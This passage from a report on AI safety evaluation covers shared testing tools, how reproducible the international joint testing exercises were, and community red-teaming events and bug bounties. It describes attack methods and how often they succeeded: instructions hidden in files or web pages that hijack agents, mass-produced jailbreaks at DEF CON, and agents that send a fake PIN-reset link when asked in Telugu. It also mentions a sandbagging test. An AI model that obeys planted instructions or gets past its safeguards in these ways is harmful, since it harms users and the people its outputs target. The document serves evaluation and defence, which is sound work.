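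- Connect deals with the link between researchers and model providers, where an organisation can audit calls and control costs.
- Run describes the computers, data and other services that researchers use every day.
- Scale explains how to run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

Teams can adopt one part of the guide without the others, and UK AISI suggests that organisations could use the whole guide as a model for "building their own AISI". The advice on connections looks especially useful after the theft of METR's credits, because a central service that tracked every call and its cost might have exposed the thief in much less than three weeks.

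The guide can't provide the computers, though. Several of the African evaluation teams described earlier depended on credits or grants that could run out, and a supercomputer is well beyond their means.

### The risks of relying on the same tools

When many evaluators use the same software, they also share its bugs. The UK institute published 24 versions of Inspect between 16 September and 31 October 2026. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several fixes that could change scores:

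- On 16 September, it fixed a fault that marked correct multiple-choice answers wrong if the model had put the letter in bold or brackets.
- On 25 September, it corrected how one scorer counts repeated words when it compares an answer with the target.
- On 29 September, it fixed a fault that could make the wrong model grade the answers when an evaluator tested several models at once.
- On 6 October, it fixed two scorers that could give full marks when the target was effectively blank after the software had tidied up the text.

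The first of these faults would have penalised a model that often used bold type, even if its answers were as accurate as its rivals'. Ten evaluators could all have found that the model was worse because they had used the same faulty code. It is therefore worth having at least one evaluator use different software for an important result.

Many people look for faults in a shared tool and everyone can get the fix, whereas a bug in one team's private code might survive for years. After a fix, evaluators who have kept their logs can rescore the old answers without rerunning the model. But they need to state which version of Inspect they used, since two teams working a month apart may have had different scorers.

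Some bugs affect the evidence that evaluators would use to check a score. On 28 October, the UK institute fixed a flaw that had let agents' commands bypass transcript recording. *Package system files*, the notes for a package that includes a copy of Inspect's log viewer, describes a bug that could show one log's details under another log's name. The package's developers patched their own copy, but that patch doesn't fix other copies.

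New evaluators are likely to start with the public tests that come with their framework, but developers can also train on those questions, deliberately or by accident. A result database can expose more questions if contributors attach them along with the correct answers. But Batzner and colleagues used these attachments to find the blank answers in HELM, so keeping everything secret would make such problems harder to find. Evaluators can limit the exposure by publishing detailed results only for public tests and keeping a holdout set, as SecureBio does.

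Shared tools may also encourage evaluators to measure whatever is easy to score. The International Network warns that automated marking can draw attention away from what an evaluator wants to know. In the email test above, a program can easily check whether a folder still exists. It is much harder to tell whether the malicious email persuaded the agent to leave an embarrassing complaint out of its summary or describe it too kindly. An evaluator in a hurry might check only whether the folder was deleted and conclude that the agent is robust.

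Shared tools also need maintenance. Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs but no single organisation has enough reason to build. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, but it relies heavily on one government institute and one company. The maintainers of *Inspect Evals*, the separate collection of ready-made tests, now accept code changes only from approved contributors and ask everyone else to report faults by uploading logs. If the British government stopped supporting Inspect, others could legally copy the code and continue the work, but they would have to find the staff. Evaluators such as Apollo Research no longer have their own framework to return to.

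## Do different evaluators get the same result?

To check whether evaluators get the same result, several of them can run the same test on the same model and compare their scores. The International Network's three joint testing exercises are probably the closest governments have come to this, but their main aim was to improve methods, and many of the institutes marked answers that another institute had produced.

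| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leads** | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), UK (hacking) |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two anonymous models in each strand |
| **Languages** | 14 in the multilingual test | 10 | 9 in the strand on leaks and fraud |
| **Tasks** | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, plus hacking tests | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 hacking puzzles |
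| **What differed between sites** | Testing software | Japan and Australia reran one language each on their own systems | Three institutes ran hacking tests with different settings; France and Korea ran variations on leaks and fraud |

### The first two exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the first exercise a proof of concept. Korea AISI's main lesson from it was that the institutes needed to align their methods. Korea AISI lists the benchmarks as GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer) and MMMLU (a knowledge test in many languages). The American institute ran MMMLU, and Adan and colleagues note that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

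*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages against requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, judged the results consistent enough, and used a single run per language after that. Japan and Australia then ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups.

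Japan's figures allow a rough comparison. In its automated scoring, hidden or conflicting instructions in Japanese succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time, so the model resisted about 36% of them. In the main results, which human markers decided, about 50% of Japanese responses in this category were acceptable for at least one model. If these figures describe the same model, they are about 14 points apart, but both the run and the grader differed, so the gap can't be attributed to either.

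The effect of the grader alone is much clearer. Japan's staff graded one model's responses to 400 Japanese prompts and judged 81 responses unacceptable. A grading model rejected 41 of those 81 and none that the staff had accepted. An evaluator using the grading model would have reported a failure rate of about 10%, while one using human graders would have reported about 20% for the same responses. Across languages, the grading model's most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

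The human marks weren't a perfect standard either. Markers could see which model had produced a response and how the grading model had graded it, which may have influenced their marks. The right answer could also depend on where the marker lived. Canada's team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses by Canadian law and culture. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

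### The third exercise: data leaks and fraud

The third exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that Singapore gave two models simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, and tasks of three kinds:

- A malicious user asks for something harmful, and the agent should refuse.
- An ordinary user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction. The agent should do the task and ignore the instruction.
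- An ordinary user's request is vague or has a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent should ask for clarification or find a safe way to do it.

Singapore ran the main tests once for each model and language. People then graded every run, and two other models also graded the runs for comparison. Model A, the larger of the two agents, passed 46% of tasks on average, and Model B passed 23%.

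Australia, Japan and Korea all checked Singapore's marks for the English tasks, and the chapters from Australia and Japan both include English pass rates. These rates apparently come from the same runs, so any difference must come from the marking. On leak tasks with a malicious instruction in a file, both countries report that Model A passed 84% and Model B passed 4%. But on the 25 vague or risky requests, Model B passed 12% (three tasks) according to Australia and 28% (seven tasks) according to Japan. Australia attributes its low figure mainly to runs where the model stopped midway or failed to use a tool. Markers could disagree about whether an agent that breaks down before doing any harm has behaved safely.

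The grading models did worse than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, Model C's grades differed from the human markers' on 15–36% of tasks and Model D's on 23–41%. Both models were usually too lenient, except in Mandarin, where they were stricter than the human markers. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the grading models classed the request as harmless.

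France found a flaw in the grading instructions. Graders had to work out which of the three kinds of task they were looking at before judging the outcome, although the organisers already knew which kind each task was. France wrote a version of the instructions that asked only about the outcome and whether the tools had worked, and tried it on a model of its own.

Translation caused errors that wouldn't arise in an ordinary question-and-answer test, because an agent's tools are computer code. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool's records, the agent searches for a name that isn't there. Even when the translators were consistent, agents sometimes turned Hindi or Telugu names back into English, and the search failed.

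Failures like these can make a model look safer than it is. Model B did 8 points better on data leaks in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. In other cases the safeguards failed. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu when told to pose as a phone company and send a customer a fake PIN-reset link.

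Korea also tested the effect of temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. It ran Model A five times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in safety.

### The third exercise: hacking

In the hacking strand, the UK and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran the tests themselves. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role. The three evaluators gave two open models, E and F, ten attempts at each of the 40 puzzles in Cybench and the 79 in Intercode. They started from the same baseline, a temperature of 0.7 and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each changed different settings.

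The choice of benchmark mattered most, as both models did far worse on Cybench. Most of the other changes had surprisingly little effect:

- **Token budget:** Doubling it to 5 million solved almost no extra puzzles. On Cybench, Model E hit the original limit in 81% of its failed attempts, but it was mostly going round in circles and wasted the extra tokens too.
- **Number of attempts:** The uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
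- **Prompt:** Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode with the ordinary prompt and 62–63% with two more elaborate ones. The main statistical analysis found no significant effect of the prompt.
- **Tools:** When the institutes took away the tool for running Python, the agents usually found a way to run it from the command line. They used far more tokens, however, and Model E struggled more when it lost the command-line tools.

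Temperature was the exception, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which model it affected. In their detailed results, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. Their list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the reversed version. The detailed results are probably right, because several separate analyses in the paper support them. The detailed results also suggest that temperature affected Model F less because it had two further settings that stopped it from choosing unlikely words. Two evaluators who both report "temperature 1.0" may therefore be using different sampling settings.

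Some of the failures came from faults in the test setup rather than from the models. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test computers couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A scan of the transcripts found problems with internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode puzzles. An evaluator whose test computers had internet access might have given the same models noticeably higher scores.

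Three institutes ran the same baseline in the hacking strand, so comparing their runs could have shown whether they got the same result. But Seah and colleagues combined the runs in a statistical model with terms for budget, tools, prompt and temperature, and no term for which institute ran the test. Their analysis therefore provides a fair amount of evidence about the effects of settings and little about whether the institutes agreed.

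### Seven sources of disagreement

Most of the problems in the exercises fall into seven categories. The table draws on the exercises, the July 2026 best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and OpenAI's May 2026 playbook.

| Source | How it can change a score | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | A provider may serve a compressed copy, or one that can read less text at a time | Exact version, provider and date |
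| **Sampling settings** | Randomness changes the answers. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, partly because providers process requests in batches | Temperature, related settings, reasoning effort and number of attempts |
| **Prompt** | Wording that suits one model may confuse another | Full text, and the versions tried and dropped |
| **Scaffold** | GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tests when its scaffold condensed earlier work to keep the important parts | Code, tools and how the scaffold handles long tasks |
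| **Time and token budget** | Extra tokens were useless to Model E but greatly improved results in other UK hacking tests | Limits on time, tokens and retries, and whether scores were still rising |
| **Grader** | One grading model halved the failure rate that people found | Grader, instructions, and agreement with human marks |
| **Safety filters** | A refusal can look like a lack of ability | Whether filters were on, and how many items the model refused |

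The Network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft guide to automated benchmarks, and refers readers to it for more detail on most of these settings. It also draws on NIST AI 800-2 for three principles of test design: a test should allow meaningful comparisons, resemble real use, and not cost more than the answer is worth. These principles often conflict. For example, a realistic test of a customer-service agent might use a company's own prompts and tools, which makes the results hard to compare with those of other tests.

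### Is the gap just chance?

Suppose two evaluators each make 200 attempts to attack the same model. One measures an attack success rate of 12% and the other 18%. A developer would probably quote the first and a critic the second, but the gap could be chance. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points

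The observed gap is 6 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −1 to 13 points, which includes zero.

If the true rates were 12% and 18%, two tests of this size would detect the gap only about 39% of the time. Each evaluator would need about 550 attempts to detect it 80% of the time.

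Even that may be too few, because the formula assumes every attempt is independent. Evaluators often try the same prompt several times, and some prompts nearly always work while others never do. In the hacking strand, Model F got the same outcome on all ten attempts for 43% of the Intercode puzzles, and Model E did for 51%. If each evaluator's 200 attempts were 20 prompts tried ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same prompt, they would be about as informative as 36 independent attempts. The standard error would then be more than 8 points.

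Evaluators who use the same test items can do better by comparing results item by item. Korea's team matched 239 English results from the third exercise with the results for the same tasks in Korean. The outcome was the same in 180 cases. In the other 59, the agent passed 50 only in English and 9 only in Korean. If language made no difference, the 59 should have split roughly evenly, so a split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance. The comparison identifies the 59 transcripts that are worth reading, but not whether the agent, the translation or the marking was responsible.

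### Why more test items may not help

If both evaluators make 10,000 attempts and still get 12% and 18%, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The two set-ups must differ in some way, and repeating each test won't remove that difference, so a reader still doesn't know which figure to believe.

Laboratories that measure things like lead in drinking water have the same problem, and they deal with it by splitting the variation in two:

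reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + within-laboratory variance

The within-laboratory part of the variance is how much one laboratory's results vary when it repeats its own test. The between-laboratory part comes from lasting differences in equipment, staff and methods. The total variance is the sum of the two parts, but because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the standard deviations can't be added in the same way.

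Take a within-laboratory standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is about what 200 independent attempts give when the success rate is 15%. Suppose that the between-laboratory figure is 4 points. This is an invented number, because nobody seems to have measured it properly for tests like these. Then:

√(4² + 2.5²) = √22.25 ≈ 4.7 points

Making four times as many attempts reduces the 2.5 to 1.25 but lowers the total only to about 4.2, and no number of attempts can bring the total below 4. If five evaluators make 200 attempts each, the standard deviation of their average is about 2.1 points, compared with 4.2 for one evaluator who makes all 1,000 attempts. This is one of the better arguments for having many evaluators, but it holds only if their errors are largely independent.

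Under these assumptions, two evaluators would typically differ by around 7 points, so a 6-point gap is ordinary. About one pair in twenty would differ by more than 13 points. A single evaluator's confidence interval usually covers only within-laboratory variation, so it can be far too narrow.

Measuring how much results vary between laboratories takes a fair number of laboratories. If three institutes ran a test and their results had a standard deviation of 4 points, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 25, even ignoring the noise within each institute. If all ten members of the Network ran the test and their results had the same standard deviation, the range would narrow to roughly 3 to 7. The Network could learn more about this variation from one simple test that every member ran than from another large exercise in which two or three members ran most of the tests.

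### A fixed protocol or everyone's best attempt?

The simplest way to reduce disagreement is to have all evaluators follow the same protocol. But if the protocol's prompt or scaffold suits a model badly, they will all underestimate that model by a similar amount.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always score answers in a comparable way, using the same criteria, rubrics and graders. They can vary how they get answers out of a model, which the Network's guide calls generation. A prompt that works poorly on a model reveals little about what it can do, so evaluators testing capabilities may need a different prompt for each model.

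Using the same grader everywhere is sensible, but it may not be enough to make scores comparable. In the third exercise, Model D correctly failed an agent on a fraud task in English but passed it on the same task in Telugu. Evaluators running a multilingual test should therefore check the grader against human marks in every language.

OpenAI starts from the claim that an evaluator wants to make, and distinguishes three kinds:

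- To claim that one model is better than another, keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use one scaffold or a small set chosen in advance.
- To claim that a model can or can't do something, use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably put together.
- To claim that safeguards work, use the strongest attack that a realistic attacker could mount, with a stated budget.

OpenAI cites METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete as an example of a good fixed set-up. When METR added tasks and switched testing software, it reported the change and retested models so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

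OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, and suggests the open-source version of Codex as a common scaffold for comparing coding agents. The baseline is reasonable because many people will use the model in Codex. Codex is more doubtful as a neutral scaffold for comparing companies, since it may suit OpenAI's models better than their rivals'.

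The 12% and 18% mean different things under these three claims. If both evaluators followed the same protocol, the gap suggests that at least one set-up is faulty. If each used their own best attack, the 18% is more informative, because an attacker would choose the better method. Averaging the two to get 15% would not be useful.

OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success when evaluators can make repeated attempts. If the first evaluator's attack costs $2 per attempt and the second's costs $4, a success costs about $17 on average with the first attack and about $22 with the second, so the attack with the lower success rate is cheaper per success.

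Free elicitation also gives evaluators more chances to fool themselves, so keeping some test items unseen until the final run is especially important. The Network's guide also recommends preregistration, which means choosing the experiments and even drafting the report before work on the model begins.

Evaluators can run a short common baseline, check that their results match, and then each try to beat it. The hacking strand of the third exercise started this way. If the baseline results match, later differences probably come from the evaluators' methods. Running the baseline first also lets evaluators find any mismatch before anyone spends a month on elicitation.

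### Proficiency tests for evaluators

Ordinary laboratories also take proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories without telling them what it contains. Each measures it in its usual way, and the organiser compares the results with a reference value:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores beyond 3 in either direction needs to find out what went wrong. Suppose the reference value is 15% and the allowed standard deviation is 4 points. An evaluator that reports 25% gets a score of (25 − 15) / 4 = 2.5, which is worth looking into but doesn't prove a mistake.

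A version for AI evaluators could have three stages, each of which isolates a different source of error.

1. **Marking.** Every evaluator marks the same few hundred transcripts, and the organiser compares their marks with those of an expert panel. This is cheap, needs no access to a model, and would have caught the disagreement between Australia and Japan.
2. **Running.** Every evaluator runs the same protocol on the same open-weight model. The organiser already knows how they mark, so any further disagreement probably comes from their software, computers or settings.
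3. **Elicitation.** Every evaluator gets a model with a hidden ability or weakness that the organiser has planted, and tries to find it by any method.

In the third stage, the organiser knows what is in the model, which is never true of a real product. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, described earlier, worked much like this, but with only one blue team. If ten teams had played, the results would have shown whether that team was unlucky or the task was very hard.

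An attack success rate is harder to check than a measurement of lead in water, because it has no true value independent of the method of attack. If all evaluators follow a fixed protocol, the organiser could use the average result from several experienced evaluators as the reference value, though they might share a mistake. If evaluators choose their own elicitation methods, it makes more sense to check whether each one found a deliberately planted weakness than how close their results were to each other.

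Evaluators may also take more care over a proficiency test than over their everyday work. Laboratories face the same temptation, which organisers can reduce by disguising the test as a routine job. That would be difficult with an AI model, since evaluators normally know whose model they are testing. A good result would show competence only in the kind of test involved. An evaluator who marks English chat transcripts accurately might still be poor at running hacking tests or judging fraud in Kiswahili.

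## How does open community testing find and report weaknesses?

Open community testing means inviting large numbers of outsiders to attack an AI system and report what they find. Testers can mostly try whatever they like, unlike the institutes in the joint exercises, which followed a common protocol, and organisers pay for results. The testing happens either at competitions and other organised events or through bug bounties, in which a company offers rewards to anyone who reports a flaw that meets its rules.

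### Three public events

Organisers ask testers to prove very different things. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes Generative Red Team 2, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an online competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK institute. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, the Singapore government's digital agency, covers an invitation-only contest.

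| | Generative Red Team 2 | Gray Swan competition | Singapore challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | Two days in August 2024 | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three hours in January 2026 |
| **Testers** | 495 conference visitors | Almost 2,000 people online | More than 80 people from 14 countries |
| **Target** | One open model, OLMo, and its safety filter | 22 models acting as agents in 44 scenarios | Seven simulated apps, in English and in regional languages |
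| **What testers had to show** | That the model contradicts its own documentation | That the agent breaks a stated rule | The secret text that the app should have protected |
| **Who judged** | A panel from the developer and a partner | An AI grader, with appeals to government experts | The contest platform |
| **Result** | 200 reports; $7,400 of a $10,000 fund paid out | 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 successes; $171,800 prize fund | Everyone solved at least one puzzle in each language; six people solved them all |

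At DEF CON, the Allen Institute for AI deliberately made claims about its OLMo model that the model couldn't meet, and challenged attendees to disprove them. A panel reviewed each reported flaw, asking whether it was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The panel sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the tester had found another example of a known kind of failure.

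During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt and a $500 prize for a systematic failure. Testers then mass-produced jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), and by the evening the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. Both the original standard and the later change frustrated one security engineer, but he learned to build systematic cases and left with $2,350.

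Some of the reports reflected the event's set-up as much as the model. When the filter caught a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter version would have sent a fixed refusal. The panel discovered this only while processing reports.

The Gray Swan competition produced far more data. Testers made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (about 3%) succeeded, and they succeeded against every model in every kind of scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* instead reports the share of user sessions that ended in a success. This averaged 12.7%, which is higher because a tester could make many attempts in one session. The session rate was 5.7% when testers attacked through the chat and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page.

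The competition is less reliable as a ranking of models. For example, OpenAI's o3 joined late, after testers had practiced for weeks, which may have inflated its rate.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later Gray Swan contest on hidden instructions. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. They again found successful attacks on every model, though some models failed much more often than others. CAISI values such contests because the testers, like real attackers, adapt to their target. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan now runs this kind of contest as a regular series, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection, the developer of Beam, and other leading developers are co-sponsoring a new three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the software that customers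 actually use.

In Singapore, testers had to extract a hidden piece of text from each app, which left little doubt about who had succeeded. They attacked the same seven apps in English and in a language from their own country. IMDA concludes that the regional-language versions were more vulnerable to most kinds of attack. This is clearly true for one of its four categories, where the success rate was 22% in English and 53% in the regional languages. In another, the rate rose from 48% to 59%, in the third it barely changed, and in the fourth it fell from 38% to 26%. The same people attacked both versions, so practice on one could also have helped them with the other.

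### What bug bounties pay for

A competition ends after a few hours or weeks, while a bounty can stay open for years. Companies decide which flaws qualify for a bounty, and they have often left out those that safety researchers care about most. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded that Google's programme excluded jailbreaks and that Meta's covered only privacy and security issues.

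The scope has since widened. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as an attacker's text taking over a customer's agent, that aren't ordinary security holes. Two teams sort the reports and can pass them to each other. The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private programmes for jailbreaks that involve particular dangers. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* announced that one of these, which started with GPT-5.5, would become permanent. It also doubled the top reward to $50,000, for a single jailbreak that defeats the company's entire biological safety challenge. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* likewise looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and is meant to test whether the company's monitoring detects them.

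Longpre and colleagues note that many programmes exclude bias, unfairness and misinformation. An invited specialist may therefore earn a good deal for a biological jailbreak, while someone who finds that a chatbot gives worse advice to women than to men may have no bounty to claim. A year with few reports of these problems may not show that they are rare, since few people will spend weeks looking for something that pays nothing.

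### Why one example is often not enough

A software bug report usually needs only one good example. If a certain file crashes a program, the developer can open the same file, reproduce the crash and look for the faulty line of code.

Language models are less predictable. In Singapore, identical prompts sometimes extracted the secret and sometimes didn't. A single failure may also be consistent with the developer's promises. If a company says its filter stops 95% of requests for help with a certain scam, a tester who gets one request through has found one of the 5% that the company already said it would miss.

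To demonstrate a flaw, a tester must show that the filter fails more often than promised. If they write 60 varied requests for the scam and the filter misses 12, that is strong evidence, provided the 60 are a fair sample. At the promised rate, they would expect about three misses, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in 10,000. The calculation is invalid if the tester tried 600 requests and reported only the 60 that made the filter look worst. At DEF CON the software recorded every prompt and answer, so testers couldn't report only the failures.

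The tester also needs to know what the system was promised to do, so that they can compare the result with it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a reporting process to address this problem. It adapts the long-standing practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software vulnerability tells the vendor first and publishes only after the vendor has had time to fix it. The AI process covers a broader range of flaws, including ones that no attacker is exploiting. Ghosh told the Stanford HAI workshop that it has four further parts: model documentation that says what the system is for, automated checking of reports, a way to settle disputes, and a scope that changes as people find new uses for AI. The DEF CON event was a trial of this approach.

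OpenAI's bounty uses a simpler statistical rule: an attack on a customer's agent must work at least half the time. This excludes flukes, but also some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 20% of the time would succeed against about 200 of 1,000 agents that read the page containing it. A handful of tries also can't settle whether an attack meets the rule. If the true success rate is 40%, a tester would still get six or more successes in ten tries about one time in six.

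### One flaw, from discovery to repair

OLMo's documentation said that the model supported all common uses. A DEF CON tester with a background in policy research noticed that this could include legal advice. The handling of the tester's report shows how reports are processed and where they can stall.

The tester showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Repeating the test is easy enough with an open model like OLMo, but Longpre and colleagues point out that companies often update hosted models without showing users the version. A flaw may then disappear before anyone confirms it.

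In the report, the tester used the recorded answers to argue that the model contradicted its documentation. Such a report is closer to a short scientific paper than to a bug report, and most visitors had never written one. The panel spent much of the event coaching people in person, which would be hard to do for thousands of reports over the internet.

To triage reports, the panel started with the checks that took the least effort and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. It could also consult legal experts. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company with nobody qualified to judge reports about a certain use should consider not supporting that use.

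**Notice to other developers.** OLMo wasn't the only model with this problem, but only its developer was present. McGregor and colleagues cite two cases in which lawyers had already given courts false case law, one from ChatGPT and the other from Google's Bard.

Sharing reports matters because many attacks work on more than one model. CAISI found that attacks that worked against more robust models were especially likely to work against less robust ones. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. At the Stanford workshop, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said it is unclear whom to tell when a flaw in a company's model also affects every business that builds on it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres where organisations subscribe to labels, so that Meta, for instance, would receive every report labelled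 "Llama 3.3".

In response, the Allen Institute for AI changed the documentation to say that OLMo wasn't meant for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to make such harms much less likely among responsible users. But the change can only help people who read the documentation, and the model could still give the same bad advice. The institute had already ruled out legal advice on another page, which the testers hadn't seen, so part of what they found was a discrepancy between two documents.

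A fix to the model itself would need another test with new prompts, because a developer can easily train a model to refuse the exact wording in a report. In the scam example, even if the model failed on none of 60 new requests, its true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, so the result would only just support the company's original claim.

The Allen Institute for AI published the changes it made during the event. Publishing details of a working attack is riskier because it helps attackers until every affected developer has a fix. Gray Swan and the UK institute built a benchmark from 4,700 of their competition's successful attacks. They planned to keep the leaderboard private and add attacks from later contests.

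### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI (published June 2026) mainly to solve the problem of notice. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Some experienced AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

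The two sides wanted different things from a new form. Testers wanted it short, while developers wanted details such as the exact version of the model and whether the tester had used it through the website or another company's product. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to about 30 in total, and starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
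- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. The third question is there because possessing or sending such material can be a crime, even as evidence. Anyone who answers yes to it is directed to the proper authorities, and the report ends there.

At the end, the tester can download the report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to the organisations they choose from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and public databases. If the report names a particular model, the software adds that model's developer and other relevant organisations to the list. The report is in a format that other organisations' software can read, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy. For the legal-advice flaw, the tester could have notified the developers of OLMo, ChatGPT and Bard at once, but would still have needed evidence for each model.

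Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. Longpre and colleagues don't yet have evidence that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it can't make a developer respond. Sending a report of an unfixed flaw to many recipients creates more chances for a leak, and it doesn't settle when the tester may publish. If one company repairs the flaw in a week and another takes six months, early publication endangers the second company's customers, but waiting stops everyone else from learning about the flaw.

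### The legal risk to testers

Someone who tests a public model uninvited may be breaking the company's terms of use. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Testers could also, at least in theory, be sued or prosecuted.

American security researchers have had some protection since 2022, when the Justice Department said it would stop charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, testing whether a chatbot is racist may not count as security research.

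In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour. The accompanying paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asks for two kinds. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits if they follow established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts, which can also end a project. The paper's most important condition is that the company can't be the only judge of good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's terms allowed this at the time.

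Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Bommasani and colleagues also backed safe harbours in their advice to California.

The clearest offer since then came from HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies. In January it published a standard promise for its customers to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, to relax some of its terms of use, and to support the tester if someone else takes legal action. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so if a shop's chatbot runs on another company's model, the shop's promise may not cover testing of that model.

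The announcement didn't name any adopters. In May, HackerOne's page for Anthropic (2026) showed that the company's old disclosure programme, which had just closed, had the standard safe harbour for security research, but the entry for the AI safe harbour was blank. A blank entry isn't a refusal, and the bounty that replaced the programme may have different terms. But the leading developers have not given the letter's signatories what they asked for. Most of the protection on offer is for security research, or for people working within the rules of a particular bounty.

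Rules written for security research can also be a poor fit for AI testing. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic, in its disclosure policy, expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. One attempt might be enough for a software bug, but a tester who needs 60 harmful-looking requests to establish an AI system's failure rate could easily look like an attacker. A useful safe harbour for AI testing would therefore have to allow repeated attempts.

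### Estimating what nobody has found

After a bounty or competition, a developer can use the overlap between two testers' lists of flaws to estimate how many flaws have not been found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose tester A finds 30 flaws and tester B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. B has found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If A's flaws are typical, B has probably found about 40% of all the flaws, so B's 24 must be about 40% of the total:

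estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together they have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, which leaves about 18 unfound. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from the low 40s to the mid-70s.

Now suppose that A and B use the same attack software, so that they tend to find the same things. Each still finds as many flaws as before, but 20 are now on both lists:

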